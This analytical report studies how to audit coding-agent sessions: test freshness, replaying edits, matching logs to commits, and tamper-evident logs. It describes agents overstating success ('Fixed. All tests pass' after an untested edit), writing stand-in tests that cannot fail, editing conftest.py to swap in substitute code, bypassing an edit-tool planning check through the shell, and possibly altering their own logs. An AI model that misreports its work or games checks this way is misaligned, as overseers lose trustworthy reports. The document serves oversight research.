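The people labelling the steps knew how each run had ended, and they used different procedures for solved and failed runs. In solved runs they looked for redundant or reversed steps. In failed runs they traced the error backwards from the failing test, which makes it easier to find fault with earlier decisions. The comparison also doesn't control for difficulty. The researchers dropped successful runs of fewer than ten steps, which probably narrowed the gap between the two groups because those runs are likely to have contained little wasted work.

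Mehtiyev and Assunção found similar failures in twelve tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though the developers' fix for each changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten. In ten of the twelve, it failed by changing the wrong part of the program's design.

One of these tasks was to fix a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution setting for display on high-resolution screens. The library saved the doubled value with the figure, so each cycle of saving and loading doubled the setting again. The developers fixed this in three lines by saving the original value. The best agent understood the doubling but edited four files of display code to try to prevent it. It had read the relevant code before editing, as good practice suggests, so a rule about order would not have corrected its mistake.

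### Why none of this shows that order matters

When runs on the same task are compared, resolved runs are longer, and agents that re-render after checking get better ratings. Neither link has yet been shown with the agent also held constant. Search loops are linked with failure on both benchmarks, but the published rates don't control for the task. The evidence for reading first and testing more comes from comparisons between different agents.

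Even if a link remained after both controls, cause and effect could run in the opposite direction. An agent may search for a long time because it has failed to find the fault. A harness that forced it to edit after nine reads would remove every search loop from the log, but wouldn't help the agent find the fault. Repeated runs of one agent on one task wouldn't settle this, because an unlucky early guess can cause both the long search and the failure. Shu and colleagues collected 750 runs of this kind, but used them to measure how much each agent's behaviour varies.

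To find out whether order matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens. A few experiments come close:

- **Warnings during the run.** Resolve rates rose in Liu and colleagues' Graphectory experiment, but the warnings covered several problems at once and gave the agent new information, so the gain can't be credited to the order of phases.
- **A diagnosis before a second attempt.** The researchers behind *CodeTracer* reran failed tasks with an explanation of the earlier mistake in the prompt. Success rates improved for every model, but the agent now knew something that it hadn't known the first time.
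- **Advice on how to work.** Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 1,909 words of general guidance on studying the footage, planning, building and reviewing an edit. It resolved 15 tasks with the guidance and 12 without, which is well within chance. The guidance also covered much more than sequence.
- **Different standing instructions.** The OpenHands harness gives a much longer description of the workflow than SWE-agent does. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands resolved 19.4 points more of the tasks, but with Claude 4 Sonnet only 3.8 points more, according to Mehtiyev and Assunção. Both sets of instructions tell the agent to explore first, edit later and then verify, so this is hardly a test of order.

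A cleaner experiment would randomly assign runs of the same agent on the same tasks to two conditions. In one, for example, the harness would block edits until the agent had read the relevant test file. Both groups would have the same model, tools, information and step limit, and the researchers would use the traces to confirm that the order had changed. The number of runs needed is a practical obstacle, since detecting a rise in the resolve rate from 70% to 75% with 80% probability takes roughly 1,250 independent runs per group. Pairing runs by task could reduce that number.

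## Whether the agent's checks cover the finished code

The order of an agent's calls may not affect its chances of success, but it does determine what a test result is evidence of. A test that passed before the last edit is evidence about a version of the code that no longer exists. The phrase "it was tested" hides this, so an analyst can replace it with four conditions and search the trace for each:

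1. A check ran. The check itself has to start, and not only the command that launches it.
2. The check passed. Its output contains positive evidence, such as a summary with passed tests and no failures.
3. The check was fresh. It ran after the last edit that could have affected its result.
4. The check exercised the behaviour in question. It would have failed if that behaviour had been wrong.

### When a check is fresh

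For a check *c*, the freshness condition is:

start time of *c* > time of the last relevant edit

An edit is relevant if it could change the result of *c*. This can include edits to the tests, the configuration or the installed packages, as well as the source code. The start time of *c* matters because a long test run may load the old code, continue in the background and finish after the agent has edited the file again. The rule also depends on finding every edit, including those made through the shell.

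Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, uses a stricter method. Each pass is stored with a digest of the source code (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and counts only if that digest matches the digest of the finished source. The digest also changes when a file is altered in a way the log doesn't record. If an agent undoes an edit, the digest returns to its old value and the earlier pass still counts, whereas the time rule would treat it as stale. The harness has to record the digest when the check runs, so this method can rarely be used on existing logs.

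Neither method limits how many actions may follow the check, as TraceProbe's late-validation rule does.

### The ten calls, condition by condition

In the constructed session about `parse_date`, the agent reported "Fixed. All tests pass." The log supports only part of that.

| Condition | Evidence in the log | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A check ran | `pytest` in calls 6 and 8 | yes |
| It passed | call 8: 12 passed | yes |
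| It was fresh | call 8 started at 10:16:19, and the `sed` edit in call 9 followed at 10:16:48 | no |
| It exercised the behaviour in question | 12 tests from one file, which may or may not include a date like "7 Oct 2026" | unclear |

The only call after the `sed` edit was `git diff`, so the agent never ran the finished code.

The passing tests also come from only one file. If other parts of the project call `parse_date`, the log contains no evidence that they still work. The evidence for the reported bug is incomplete too, because the agent never reran the script from call 4, which had reproduced the error with the exact date from the user's complaint. One of the 12 tests may use a similar date, which an analyst with the full log can check because call 3 printed the test file. The failed test in call 6 doesn't show whether one does, because the agent hadn't run the file before its first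 edit and the test could already have been failing. Rerunning the script after the `sed` edit would have checked for the reported error again.

### Starting a test command is not enough

Gao studied 118 repair attempts by two open-weight models on 31 tasks and recorded each check as PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. UNKNOWN covers runs that crashed before reaching the test. In one task from the web framework Django, the agent edited the function `call_command` and used a name it had not imported. Django's test runner calls the same function while starting up, so the runner crashed before either of the two requested test suites began. The agent still claimed to have fixed the bug.

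A success message can also appear when no tests ran. Gao ran a helper script without `npm`, which it needs to run tests, and the script could still end with a message that all tests were clean. A search for test commands would count the crashed Django run as a check, and a search for success messages would count the helper's output as a pass. An analyst should look for evidence that individual tests ran, such as their names or a count.

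### How often a first pass is right

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often an agent's own checks lead to the right verdict. They ran ten models in Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives the model a terminal and doesn't tell it to test its work. Each model attempted all 89 TerminalBench 2.1 tasks three times.

Three language models read each run and located the point where the agent first had a complete solution. They then classified the agent's checks from that point up to the first repair. To test whether the solution was correct, the researchers replayed the agent's commands up to the first complete solution in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's own tests.

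Under their broad definition, a check requires the agent to obtain outside evidence about at least one requirement of the task after a complete solution exists. Running tests, compiling the program or trying it on an input all count, and so does opening a finished file with `cat` or listing it with `ls`. A statement that the code looks correct doesn't count, and neither does a command run before the solution is complete. The `git diff` in call 10 could therefore be a check.

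| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which a check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Correct solutions that passed the agent's checks | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Passes that were right | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |

Error signals were more reliable than passes, mainly because most first solutions were wrong. On average, only 32% were correct. Out of 100 first solutions, about 29 of the 32 correct ones would pass the agent's checks, but so would about 26 of the 68 wrong ones, so only 29 of the 55 passes would be for correct code. Counting both passes and error signals, about 71 of the 100 verdicts would be right.

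All these checks came before any change to the solution, so staleness can't explain the false passes. Most of the checks that wrongly passed must have missed the broken behaviour. Some were probably very weak, since a command that only confirmed that a file existed could count as a pass.

How reliable a pass is also depends on the model. Solutions that passed the model's own checks were correct 64.2% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 29.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, even though GPT-5.5 exposed only 49.6% of its wrong solutions and Qwen3.5-9B exposed 69.8%. GPT-5.5 produced far fewer wrong solutions, and its remaining errors may have been harder to find.

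The 51.5% applies to the first complete solution, not to the code the agent stopped with. After repairs, the average share of correct solutions rose to 57.3%. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 hand-checked runs, the three judges were right about 77% to 87% of the time, although majority voting probably removed some of their errors.

### Green, then claimed

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) examined the point at which an agent submits its work. Their benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, working on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade every submission, but the agent never learns the result. Cuadron and Gupta call a submission a silent miss if it fails the hidden tests for its own request.

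To find out what agents had checked before submitting, they searched the commands, outputs and messages with fixed text rules.

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ran tests | the agent called a test runner such as `pytest`, or ran a Python script of assertions that writes no project file |
| Last run passed | the last test command reported passes and no failures, or its script exited cleanly |
| Claimed success | one of the last three non-empty messages states success, and the final message contains no hedge |
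| Green, then claimed | all of the above |

These rules don't require the last test run to come after the last edit. The constructed session would count as "green, then claimed" even though the `sed` command changed the file after the tests. The label therefore shows that a check ran and passed, but not that it was relevant or ran on the finished code.

Cuadron and Gupta applied the rules to 300 silent misses and 300 accepted submissions by five models. All 600 came from earlier runs in which one conversation covered the whole chain. Of the misses, 61.3% were "green, then claimed", compared with 49.7% of the accepted submissions. The 61.3% is not an error rate, because they chose equal numbers of misses and accepted submissions.

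Ten models made 55,487 submissions in the main benchmark, and 8.6% of these failed the hidden tests. Agents had called a test runner before 97% of the submissions, but a passing run made almost no difference to the failure rate, which was 8.3% after a passing run and about 9% without one. The second figure is calculated from the share of failures that followed a passing run, which was 59%.

Passes were wrong much more often in the terminal-agent study, almost half the time, but the agents' first solutions were also much less likely to be correct. Most first solutions on TerminalBench were wrong, and a pass raised the chance of a correct one from 32% to 52%. In BOBA, more than 91% of submissions were correct with or without a pass, so a pass there is more often right but adds less information about whether the code is correct. One likely reason is that agents have already repaired the errors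 their tests could find, leaving mostly errors that those tests miss.

Running more of the project's existing tests didn't clearly help either. In 93 of the 184 misses where the agent saw tests pass and then claimed success, the last passing run was of the repository's own test suite. The suite may still help, since agents may run it more often on difficult requests. In at least 43 of the 300 misses, an analyst could have found a warning in the log, because the agent's output named a test that later failed in grading and last reported that test as failing.

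The rules also leave room for interpretation. An independent re-implementation lowered the green-then-claimed share of misses from 61.3% to 56.3%, or from 184 to about 169 of the 300, while the share that ran tests went from 99.7% to 100%. It is easy to tell whether an agent called `pytest`, but deciding whether its last run passed and its closing message claimed success involves more choices. In a check on 20 requests, the last-run rule agreed with a language model's labels on 18. The five-point shift is nearly half the size of the gap between misses and accepted submissions, so a small difference between two such studies could come from the code that applies the rules.

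### Linking a claim to the delivered version

An audit can require that a check ran on the code the agent actually delivered. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, do this for repair tasks into which they introduce faults, such as a read-only folder or a lost connection to the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. To finish, the agent calls a tool named `task_complete`, which has a field called `verified` for reporting whether tests passed. The audit sorts each `verified=true` claim into one of three groups:

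- Supported: a task-related run succeeded on the delivered version of the source, in the real project folder.
- Contradicted: a review found evidence against the claim.
- Unresolved: the record settles it neither way.

An agent that sets `verified=false` makes no positive claim, so the audit doesn't count its report as supported or contradicted.

Requiring checks to run in the real project folder excludes some that would count if only their timing mattered. In one task, the source folder of the library `sqlparse` was read-only, and Gemini 3.5 Flash edited a throwaway copy instead. A test of that copy could run after every edit without covering the delivered code. Agents also tried to change `tests/conftest.py`, a file that `pytest` loads at startup, so that the tests would run a substitute for the locked source file.

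Chen and colleagues also made fresh checks nearly impossible in some runs by cutting off the sandbox just after the agent's first confirmed change to the source. Without a special tool for asking a human for help, agents ended 78.8% of these 816 runs with `verified=false`. They did so in only 12.1% of runs when the project's test files were unreadable but the sandbox still worked.

Some of the remaining runs ended because the agent ran out of steps, not with a false claim. An agent that can't open the project's tests can still run the repaired function on an example, which may support `verified=true`. Even when the sandbox is lost, a single shell command can save an edit and test it before the connection fails. Each claim therefore has to be compared with its own trace.

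For temporary faults, which clear after one or two failed calls, the researchers use a simpler rule. It accepts `verified=true` only if a test run succeeded in the real project folder, and it excludes tests written by the agent. The rule also takes into account how the command was built, because in a command such as `pytest | tail -5` the exit code normally comes from `tail` and can be 0 even if tests fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a run that satisfies this rule may still not test the bug the agent was asked to fix.

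### Passing tests that miss the behaviour

The hardest condition to establish is that a check exercised the behaviour in question. Gao gives an example from Django, where the task was to repair an output wrapper, which passes text to another output. Programs often hold text back to send it in batches, and `flush()` sends it immediately, but the wrapper's `flush()` had no effect on the underlying output.

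Qwen3-Coder-30B left `flush()` as it was and made every `write()` flush the output instead. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again and then checks whether a flush occurred at any point, so the flushes from `write()` were enough to pass it. The patch failed when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit `flush()` call. The patch also caused an error with outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

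This pass would meet a common standard for a relevant test, which is to fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code. The official test did both, so the standard isn't sufficient. It is still a useful minimum, because a test that already passes on the broken code can't be evidence that the agent fixed it.

Some agents write tests that don't meet even this minimum. Gao searched 2,283 submitted patches for scripts that tested a stand-in for the real program, and studied five cases closely. In all five, the agent's script passed on the original broken code, the official fix and the agent's own patch. Checks of the real program's behaviour passed only with the official fix. Two of the agents submitted their work after their scripts passed.

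A stand-in can contain the same misunderstanding as the patch. If an agent wrongly believes that a function should return dates in day-first order, it may write both the function and the expected answer that way, and the test will pass. A test that imports the real program can still miss the relevant code. In one of Gao's five cases, the script loaded Django but supplied the database results itself, so the code that orders them never ran.

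Gao selected these cases for what they could explain, so they don't show how common such tests are. They do suggest what an analyst can look for in a trace: whether the agent ran the same test before its fix and saw it fail, whether the test calls the changed function, and where the expected answer came from. An expected answer taken from the user's request is better evidence than one the agent invented after writing the code.

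A relevant check must also cover existing behaviour that the agent could have broken. In 38.5% of the first failures in BOBA's chains, the code passed every hidden test for the new request but broke something that had worked before. Cuadron and Gupta trace one such failure in `cleo`, a library for building command-line programs. GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are annotations placed above a function. Two of them could each register a command without the others. The next request was to make all three work together on one function.

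In its new conversation, the agent tested the combined form. All 41 visible application tests passed, and it reported that implementation and validation were complete. The combined form worked, but the two decorators no longer registered a command on their own, and two hidden tests from the earlier request failed. The agent's checks were fresh, but they exercised the new feature and not the older one, which the same edit had changed.

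### When the last edit looks harmless

Late edits are often trivial, and the definition of freshness counts only relevant ones. If the agent only added a comment after its tests passed, the result should still hold. In several of Gao's experiments, adding a comment to the source as a control left the test outcomes unchanged.

Whether an edit made after a check matters depends on the check. Changing a comment normally can't affect what a Python function returns, but it can affect the result of a style check, and some comments are instructions to style checkers. If an analyst has the file from before and after the edit, a parser can show whether the code itself changed, because it discards ordinary comments. If only the edit command is available, the analyst has to guess whether the edit was harmless.

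The `sed` edit in the constructed session shows how easily that guess can be wrong. Renaming a variable shouldn't change what the function does, but this command also replaces `fmt` inside longer names and quoted text. If `parse_date` accepts an argument called `fmt`, the command renames that too, and any code elsewhere that still uses the old name will fail. If `fmt` is only a variable inside the function, the edit is probably safe. The diff from call 10 would help an analyst tell which case applies, though rerunning the tests would be stronger evidence.

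The agent's test run predates the `sed` edit, so it does not support the claim "All tests pass" for the finished file. The claim could still be true, since the log contains no failed test after the edit. An analyst could run the 12 tests on the delivered file to find out, but the result would not show what the agent had verified during its session.

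## Matching the log to the files and commits left behind

An analyst can check whether the log accounts for everything in `src/dates.py` by rebuilding the file from the log and comparing the result with the file the agent left. Rerunning the tests can't show this, because they only check whether the file works.

### Rebuilding a file from its edits

The method has four steps:

1. Take the file as it stood in the commit from which the session started. Call this version F₀.
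2. Apply the successful edits from the log in order, so that Fᵢ is the file after edit *i*.
3. Compute a hash (a digest, as in the freshness check) of the last version, Fₙ, and of the delivered file, D.
4. If the hashes differ, compare Fₙ and D line by line.

unexplained change = difference between Fₙ and D

The log of the constructed session contains two calls to the edit tool, calls 5 and 7. Applying them to the starting version gives a rebuilt file that doesn't match the delivered one. Every line that differs has `fmt` in the rebuilt file and `date_format` in the delivered one, which is the replacement that the `sed` command in call 9 makes. After running that command on the rebuilt file, its hash matches the delivered file's, so the three edits are enough to produce the delivered file.

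The log also helps date the change. Call 10 printed the difference between the last commit and the file at 10:16:55. If applying that difference to the starting version yields the delivered file, the file ended up as it was at call 10. The renaming therefore happened between calls 7 and 10, when the agent ran only `pytest` and `sed`. A person could have made the same replacement by hand in those seconds, but nothing suggests that anyone did.

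Sometimes no logged command explains the difference. A formatter may have run automatically, the user may have changed the file in an editor, or another agent may have been working in the same folder. An analyst can test the first explanation by running the project's formatter on the rebuilt file and comparing the hashes again. The content of a change rarely shows whether a person or another agent made it.

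The starting version can also be wrong. Changes the user hadn't committed when the session began will look like unexplained changes at the end. Here, call 2 printed the file before the first edit, so the analyst can compare that output with the commit. Many edit tools replace one exact piece of text with another, so a replay will break off if that text is missing from the rebuilt file. If the same edit succeeded in the session, something else had already changed the file.

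Matching hashes don't rule out a change that the agent later reversed.

### When agents bypass the edit tool

Edits like call 9 can account for a large share of an agent's changes. *Before the First Edit?* (Varun, 2026) examined public traces of PAUSE, a method that makes an agent stop and plan when it first asks to edit a source file. PAUSE never triggered in 239 of the 500 runs that used the Pi coding harness, yet many of those 239 ended with changed source code.

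| Evidence in the trace | Runs |
|---|---|
| PAUSE never triggered | 239 |
| The final patch changes an existing Python file | 136 |
| The edit tool returned an error on such a file | 128 |
| A shell command that appears to write to the same file followed the error | 90 |
| Identical reads just before and after such a command returned different text | 7 |

In 125 of the 128 runs with an error, the agent supplied the edit in a format the tool didn't accept. Many agents then apparently turned to the shell. Only 14 of the 136 runs contain a successful edit-tool call on one of the changed Python files. In the other 122, about a quarter of all 500 runs, replaying the edit calls would leave those files as they were at the start.

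That share reflects one harness and one recurring format error, so it may be much lower elsewhere. The evidence for individual shell commands is also weaker than the table may suggest. Only the seven runs in the last row contain direct evidence that the text changed around the command, because in the others the agent didn't read the file in the same way before and after running it.

Searching the commands for file writes misses some of these edits. Varun's first search found neither a shell write nor a successful edit call in 47 of the 136 runs. Commands that copy or move files accounted for 22 of those runs, and Python code that writes to a file accounted for another 24. The last run used a script that built the file's path while running, so the path never appeared in a command.

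A command that appears to write to a file may also leave it unchanged, for example by saving text identical to what was already there. The exit code doesn't reliably show whether the file changed. In one of Varun's tests, a command changed the file and then ended with an error code.

### What a snapshot at each call would add

If the harness hashes the project's files before and after every call, an analyst doesn't have to infer from the command whether it changed a file. Varun tested this with 39 constructed actions on files from three Python projects. The hashes correctly identified all 24 actions that changed the source file and all 15 that didn't. A published rule that searches shell commands for fixed strings found only 6 of the 21 changes made through the shell and wrongly flagged 3 of the 9 shell commands that changed nothing. The strings included `python -c`, for example, but not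 `python3 -c`.

In the constructed session, snapshots would show the hash of `src/dates.py` changing during calls 5, 7 and 9. If the hash after call 7 differs from the hash before call 8, something other than a logged call probably changed the file, such as the user, another agent or a command still running in the background.

A hash shows that a file changed but not how, so the harness must also save the contents to recover the change. Varun's snapshots covered only Python files and missed any change that a command made and reversed before it finished. They have also been tested little on shell edits outside the constructed actions. Fifty-one of his live runs changed a Python file, and the first change in each came through the edit tool.

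If there are no snapshots, an analyst can rerun all the logged actions, including the shell commands, in a fresh copy of the project. Varun did this for his own runs and reproduced the file hashes each time. The printed output differed in 4 of 240 runs in one group and 1 of 76 in another, because of failed network requests and the name of a temporary folder. It is therefore better to compare file hashes than printed output. Ordinary sessions are harder to rerun because their commands may depend on the network, the date or software that has since changed.

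### Linking sessions to commits

To compare the replay with a delivered file, the analyst has to find the right commit in the project's history. Git, the version-control program, identifies each commit by a hash that depends on the files, the message and the preceding commit. If the agent makes the commit itself, the command's output in the log normally includes a short form of this hash. If the user commits the work later, the log won't contain the hash, and the analyst has to look for commits around the end of the session that change the same files.

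Entire, the tool behind SWE-chat, links the session log to a commit when someone makes the commit. Entire's *Capture Checkpoints* describes two sets of hooks, which are programs that run automatically at certain events. One set collects the session while the agent works, and the other adds a line such as `Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7` to the commit message. The identifier in that line points to the stored session data.

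Entire puts the identifier in the message because commit hashes often change. Git creates a commit with a new hash when someone amends a commit, reapplies commits on a different starting point (a rebase), copies a commit elsewhere (a cherry-pick), or combines several commits into one (a squash). Git can attach notes to a commit without changing it, but Entire points out that these notes stay attached to the old hash and that an ordinary push doesn't upload them.

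| Link | After a rebase or amendment | After a squash | With parallel sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit hash in the log | points to the old commit | points to one of the commits that the squash replaced | several logs may name the same commit |
| Identifier in the commit message | survives if the message does | the new message may contain several identifiers, or none | one identifier can cover several sessions |
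| Time and changed files | the commit may carry the time of the rewrite | one commit covers work from different times | several sessions may fit |

Scarlett (2026), writing for Entire, says that the identifier can survive all four operations. It is lost if someone deletes it while rewriting the commit message. The program also needs to update its local records when commits are rewritten. A pull request by peyton-alt (2026) adds this for amendments and rebases, but doesn't cover some other rewrites, including those on a remote server that the program can't observe.

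When the link between a log and its commit has broken, an analyst can match them by the changes they contain. Git can compute a patch ID, which is a hash of the changed lines instead of the whole commit, and it normally stays the same after a rebase without conflicts. After a squash, the analyst has to replay the sessions together and compare the result with the combined commit.

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record that identifies a commit by its hash. They recommend creating the record only after the commit reaches the project's main branch, which avoids much of the problem because earlier rewrites on a developer's own machine don't affect the record.

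### Which lines came from the agent

Correctly linking a log to a commit doesn't show who wrote each line. In Entire, one session can produce many checkpoints, and one checkpoint can draw on several sessions. Its command for looking up a line's origin labels the whole commit, so a line the user edited by hand inside an agent's commit counts as AI work. The command also relies on Git's record of which commit last changed a line, and Entire warns that a rebase, a squash or a manually resolved conflict can reassign the line to another commit.

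Baumann and colleagues trace individual lines in SWE-chat by replaying the session. They start from the parent commit and apply the agent's file-changing tool calls in order. After each call they compare the old and new versions and mark every line as either original or written by the agent. The last step compares the result with the commit. This gives two measures:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

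code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines present after its last edit

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and the user commits 90 of the final 100. The agent wrote 120 lines in total, so its coding efficiency is 90/120, or 75%, while its survival rate is 90/100, or 90%. For SWE-chat, the 59.4% given earlier is the coding efficiency, and the survival rate was 65.4%.

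The method counts lines that the agent wrote but that are missing from the commit as deletions by the human. These made up 29.8% of what the agents wrote. However, a missing line shows only that the replay and the commit differ. If the agent removed its own code with a shell command that the replay misses, the method wrongly counts this as a deletion by the human. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of the counted deletions by hand and found that in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. This check doesn't show whether the human or the agent removed the code.

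A transcript may also describe versions of a file that never existed if a person and an agent edited the file at the same time. If two agents worked in parallel, each agent's edits appear as unexplained changes in the other's replay, so the analyst has to merge both logs in time order and replay them together. When Baumann and colleagues combined session data with committed lines, they kept only the 47.7% of sessions that had an unambiguous match.

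### Why believe the log

So far the log has been the reference for judging the files, but a session log on a developer's machine is an ordinary text file. The user can edit it, and so can an agent whose shell has write access to the folder.

Replaying the log reveals some kinds of tampering. If someone removed calls 9 and 10 from the constructed session, the log would end with 12 passing tests and the agent's report would look well supported, but the remaining edits would no longer produce the delivered file. If someone removed only call 6, the failed test run, the replay would still produce the delivered file because a test run normally doesn't change the source code.

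A hash chain can detect both changes. Each record is stored with a hash that also covers the previous record's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ denotes concatenation. Removing call 6 changes every hash from that point on. But the chain alone is weak protection, because anyone who can rewrite the file can also recompute the hashes. They can even cut off the last calls without recomputing anything, since the first eight records still form a valid chain. The last hash therefore has to be kept where the person or agent editing the log can't reach it.

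A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the log. The signer signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the contents haven't changed since. The signature is only trustworthy if access to the secret key is controlled, because an agent that can use the key can sign an altered log. Storing a copy of the log externally protects that copy from later changes and deletion, as long as neither the agent nor the user can modify it there, but it can't restore anything that was missing before the upload.

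### A signed record of the session

Kainan and Hershman combine signatures with external storage. Their session log contains the prompts, the agent's messages, and each tool call with its input and result. For each file write, it also contains hashes of the file before and after the call. The harness, or a program attached to it, uploads the log to a registry and signs a separate statement when the work is complete. The statement names the resulting commit and cites each session log by its location and SHA-256 hash, a type of file fingerprint.

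Before the code is merged or released, an automatic gate checks that the statement comes from an authorised signer and names the right commit. It then fetches the logs and recomputes their hashes. If the statement is missing or a log has changed, the gate blocks the code. The agent must not have access to the signing key or the stored logs.

Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a company that sells software registries, and they describe a design without reporting results from its use. They note that a signature does not show that the statement includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true, and that it doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the statement. The record also omits any session that never reached the collecting program. If three sessions contributed to a commit and the statement cites only two, the signature and both hashes will still be valid. A replay could expose the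 third session if that session left changes that the other two don't explain.

The file hashes make such comparisons easier, but the paper's code-development examples include them only for the dedicated write tool. A collector built that way would have no hash for the `sed` edit in call 9. In one of these examples, the agent reports adding rate limiting to a new file, but the hash logged after the write is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The values are illustrative, so this is probably a placeholder. In a real log, a valid signature would show that the record hadn't changed since it was signed, but not whether the agent's message or the hash was correct.

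### Marking the trace itself

Signatures and hash chains are useful only if they stay with the log. They often get lost when someone exports a trace to a public dataset or copies part of it into a paper. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the evidence into the agent's visible actions.

A program around the agent inserts read-only actions, called seals, after certain edits and test runs. A secret key and the preceding actions determine which of 12 forms each seal takes. A verifier with the same key recalculates the expected form. If someone has changed a protected part of the trace, the seal still matches by chance about 1 time in 12. Another seal covers each pair of segments, which lowers the chance of missing a simple substitution to about 1 in 144. A final seal covers the end of the trace.

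Zeng and colleagues tested this with three harnesses and three models. The verifier detected 95.5% to 100% of changes to a single eligible action or seal, depending on the combination of harness and model. It located them much less precisely. In a test with random changes to one action, 95.8% of the changes fell within a region that the verifier reported, but the median region was 15 actions long. The average trace had about 41 actions, so the verifier typically narrowed the search to about a third of the session.

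Detection was weakest, at 84.8% with one model, when Zeng and colleagues deleted half the actions in OpenHands traces. Deleting an action together with its seal can remove both the change and the evidence of it. Many of these traces also lacked the final seal, which would have provided a second check.

The marking had no clear effect on success. Agents solved 26.9% of tasks with it and 26.3% without it. But in SWE-agent it added about seven actions per trace, all of them reads that the model hadn't requested. Counting these reads as inspection would overstate how much the agent looked at the code, so studies of agent behaviour need to remove them first.

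TrajMark also protects only the order of edits and test runs and the files they name, not the full commands or their output. Someone could change "1 failed, 11 passed" to "12 passed" in call 6 without breaking a seal. The marks don't tie the trace to a particular commit or session, so a genuine trace from another session would pass. Anyone with the secret key can produce valid marks. An alarm may also come from a software failure instead of tampering. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed or hash-chained logs wherever these can be preserved.

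### What an intact log cannot prove

All of these protections begin when a record is created. The table shows what replay and a protected log would each reveal about the constructed session. The protected log has either a hash chain whose last hash is stored elsewhere or a signature over the whole log, made with a key the agent can't use.

| What happened to the log | Does replay reveal it? | Does the protected log reveal it? |
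|---|---|---|
| Someone later removed call 6, the failed test | no | yes |
| Someone later removed calls 9 and 10, including the `sed` edit | yes | yes |
| The harness never recorded call 9 | yes | no |
| The harness never recorded call 6 | no | no |

In the last case, the log is intact, its signature is valid, and its edits reproduce the delivered file, but the failed test is missing. A second, independent record could reveal the gap. Kainan and Hershman describe a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its model or tools and records the traffic without relying on the harness's log. An analyst could compare the two records call by call, but would still miss any call that bypassed both.

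## Checking the agent's report against the record

Once an analyst understands the trace, the checks and the delivered files, they can check the agent's final report against them. Most reports contain several claims, so a single verdict on the whole message would hide which ones are true. For example, "I fixed the bug, added a test and deployed the result" contains three claims that each need different evidence, and two could be true even if the third is false.

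### Four steps and four verdicts

The check has four steps:

1. Split the report into claims. A claim is a statement that evidence could confirm or refute, such as "I added a format for month names". "The code is much cleaner now" is an opinion, so the analyst leaves it out.
2. Identify each claim's object (a file, a feature, a running service), its conditions (the inputs and settings under which it should hold) and its version (the finished file, for example, or a particular commit).
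3. Find the calls and files that bear on the claim. A result counts as evidence only if it concerns the same object, conditions and version.
4. Give each claim one of four verdicts.

The table applies the four verdicts to one claim, "The tests pass".

| Verdict | Meaning | A record that would lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | the evidence establishes the claim | the tests passed after the last edit |
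| Contradicted | the evidence shows that the claim is false | the tests failed after the last edit |
| Unsupported | the claim goes beyond the evidence | the tests passed, but the agent then edited the code |
| Undecidable | the evidence that could settle the claim is missing | a subagent ran the tests, and its log is lost |

If the log is complete and contains no relevant test run, the claim is "unsupported" because the agent claimed more than it had established. If part of the log is missing, the claim is "undecidable", since the agent may have had good evidence that the analyst can't see. An analyst who marks both unsupported will blame agents for gaps left by deleted files and truncated output.

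Some claims don't need a test to support them. If an agent reports that it renamed a variable, the edit itself is enough evidence, though it wouldn't support a claim that the program still works.

### The verdict on "Fixed. All tests pass."

In the constructed session, the agent claims in its four-word report on `parse_date` that the bug is gone and the tests pass. Both claims are in the present tense, so they are about the finished file. The table covers both readings of "all tests".

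| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed how `parse_date` handles dates | calls 5 and 7 edited the function, and the changes are in the delivered file | supported |
| `parse_date` now accepts "7 Oct 2026" | the agent never reran the script that had reproduced the error, and never ran the finished code | unsupported |
| The 12 tests in `tests/test_dates.py` pass | they passed in call 8, before the `sed` edit in call 9 | unsupported |
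| Every test in the project passes | the agent ran only one test file | unsupported |

The log contradicts none of the claims, because it contains no failure after the last edit. The last two rows contain the same claim if `tests/test_dates.py` is the project's only test file, which the analyst can check by listing the test files.

An accurate report would need only a few more words: the agent added a date format, the 12 tests passed, and it then renamed a variable without rerunning them. The record supports every claim in that version, and the user learns which command to run next. "I made some changes to the date code" would also be accurate but would tell the user almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators test a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much.

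A text rule such as TraceProbe's, which flags words like "fixed" when no successful test follows, would flag this message too, but it couldn't separate the supported claim from the three unsupported ones.

### Where real reports go wrong

Yang and colleagues checked agents' claims from real sessions in SWE-chat. They started from 1,221 examples that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it, which left 395 claims. They could establish what was wrong with 339 of these, but not with the other 56, because the records didn't show the state of the work at the time, even though the agent had conceded the point.

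| Category | Claims | Share of the 339 | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | the agent announces success although a required part is missing or doesn't work |
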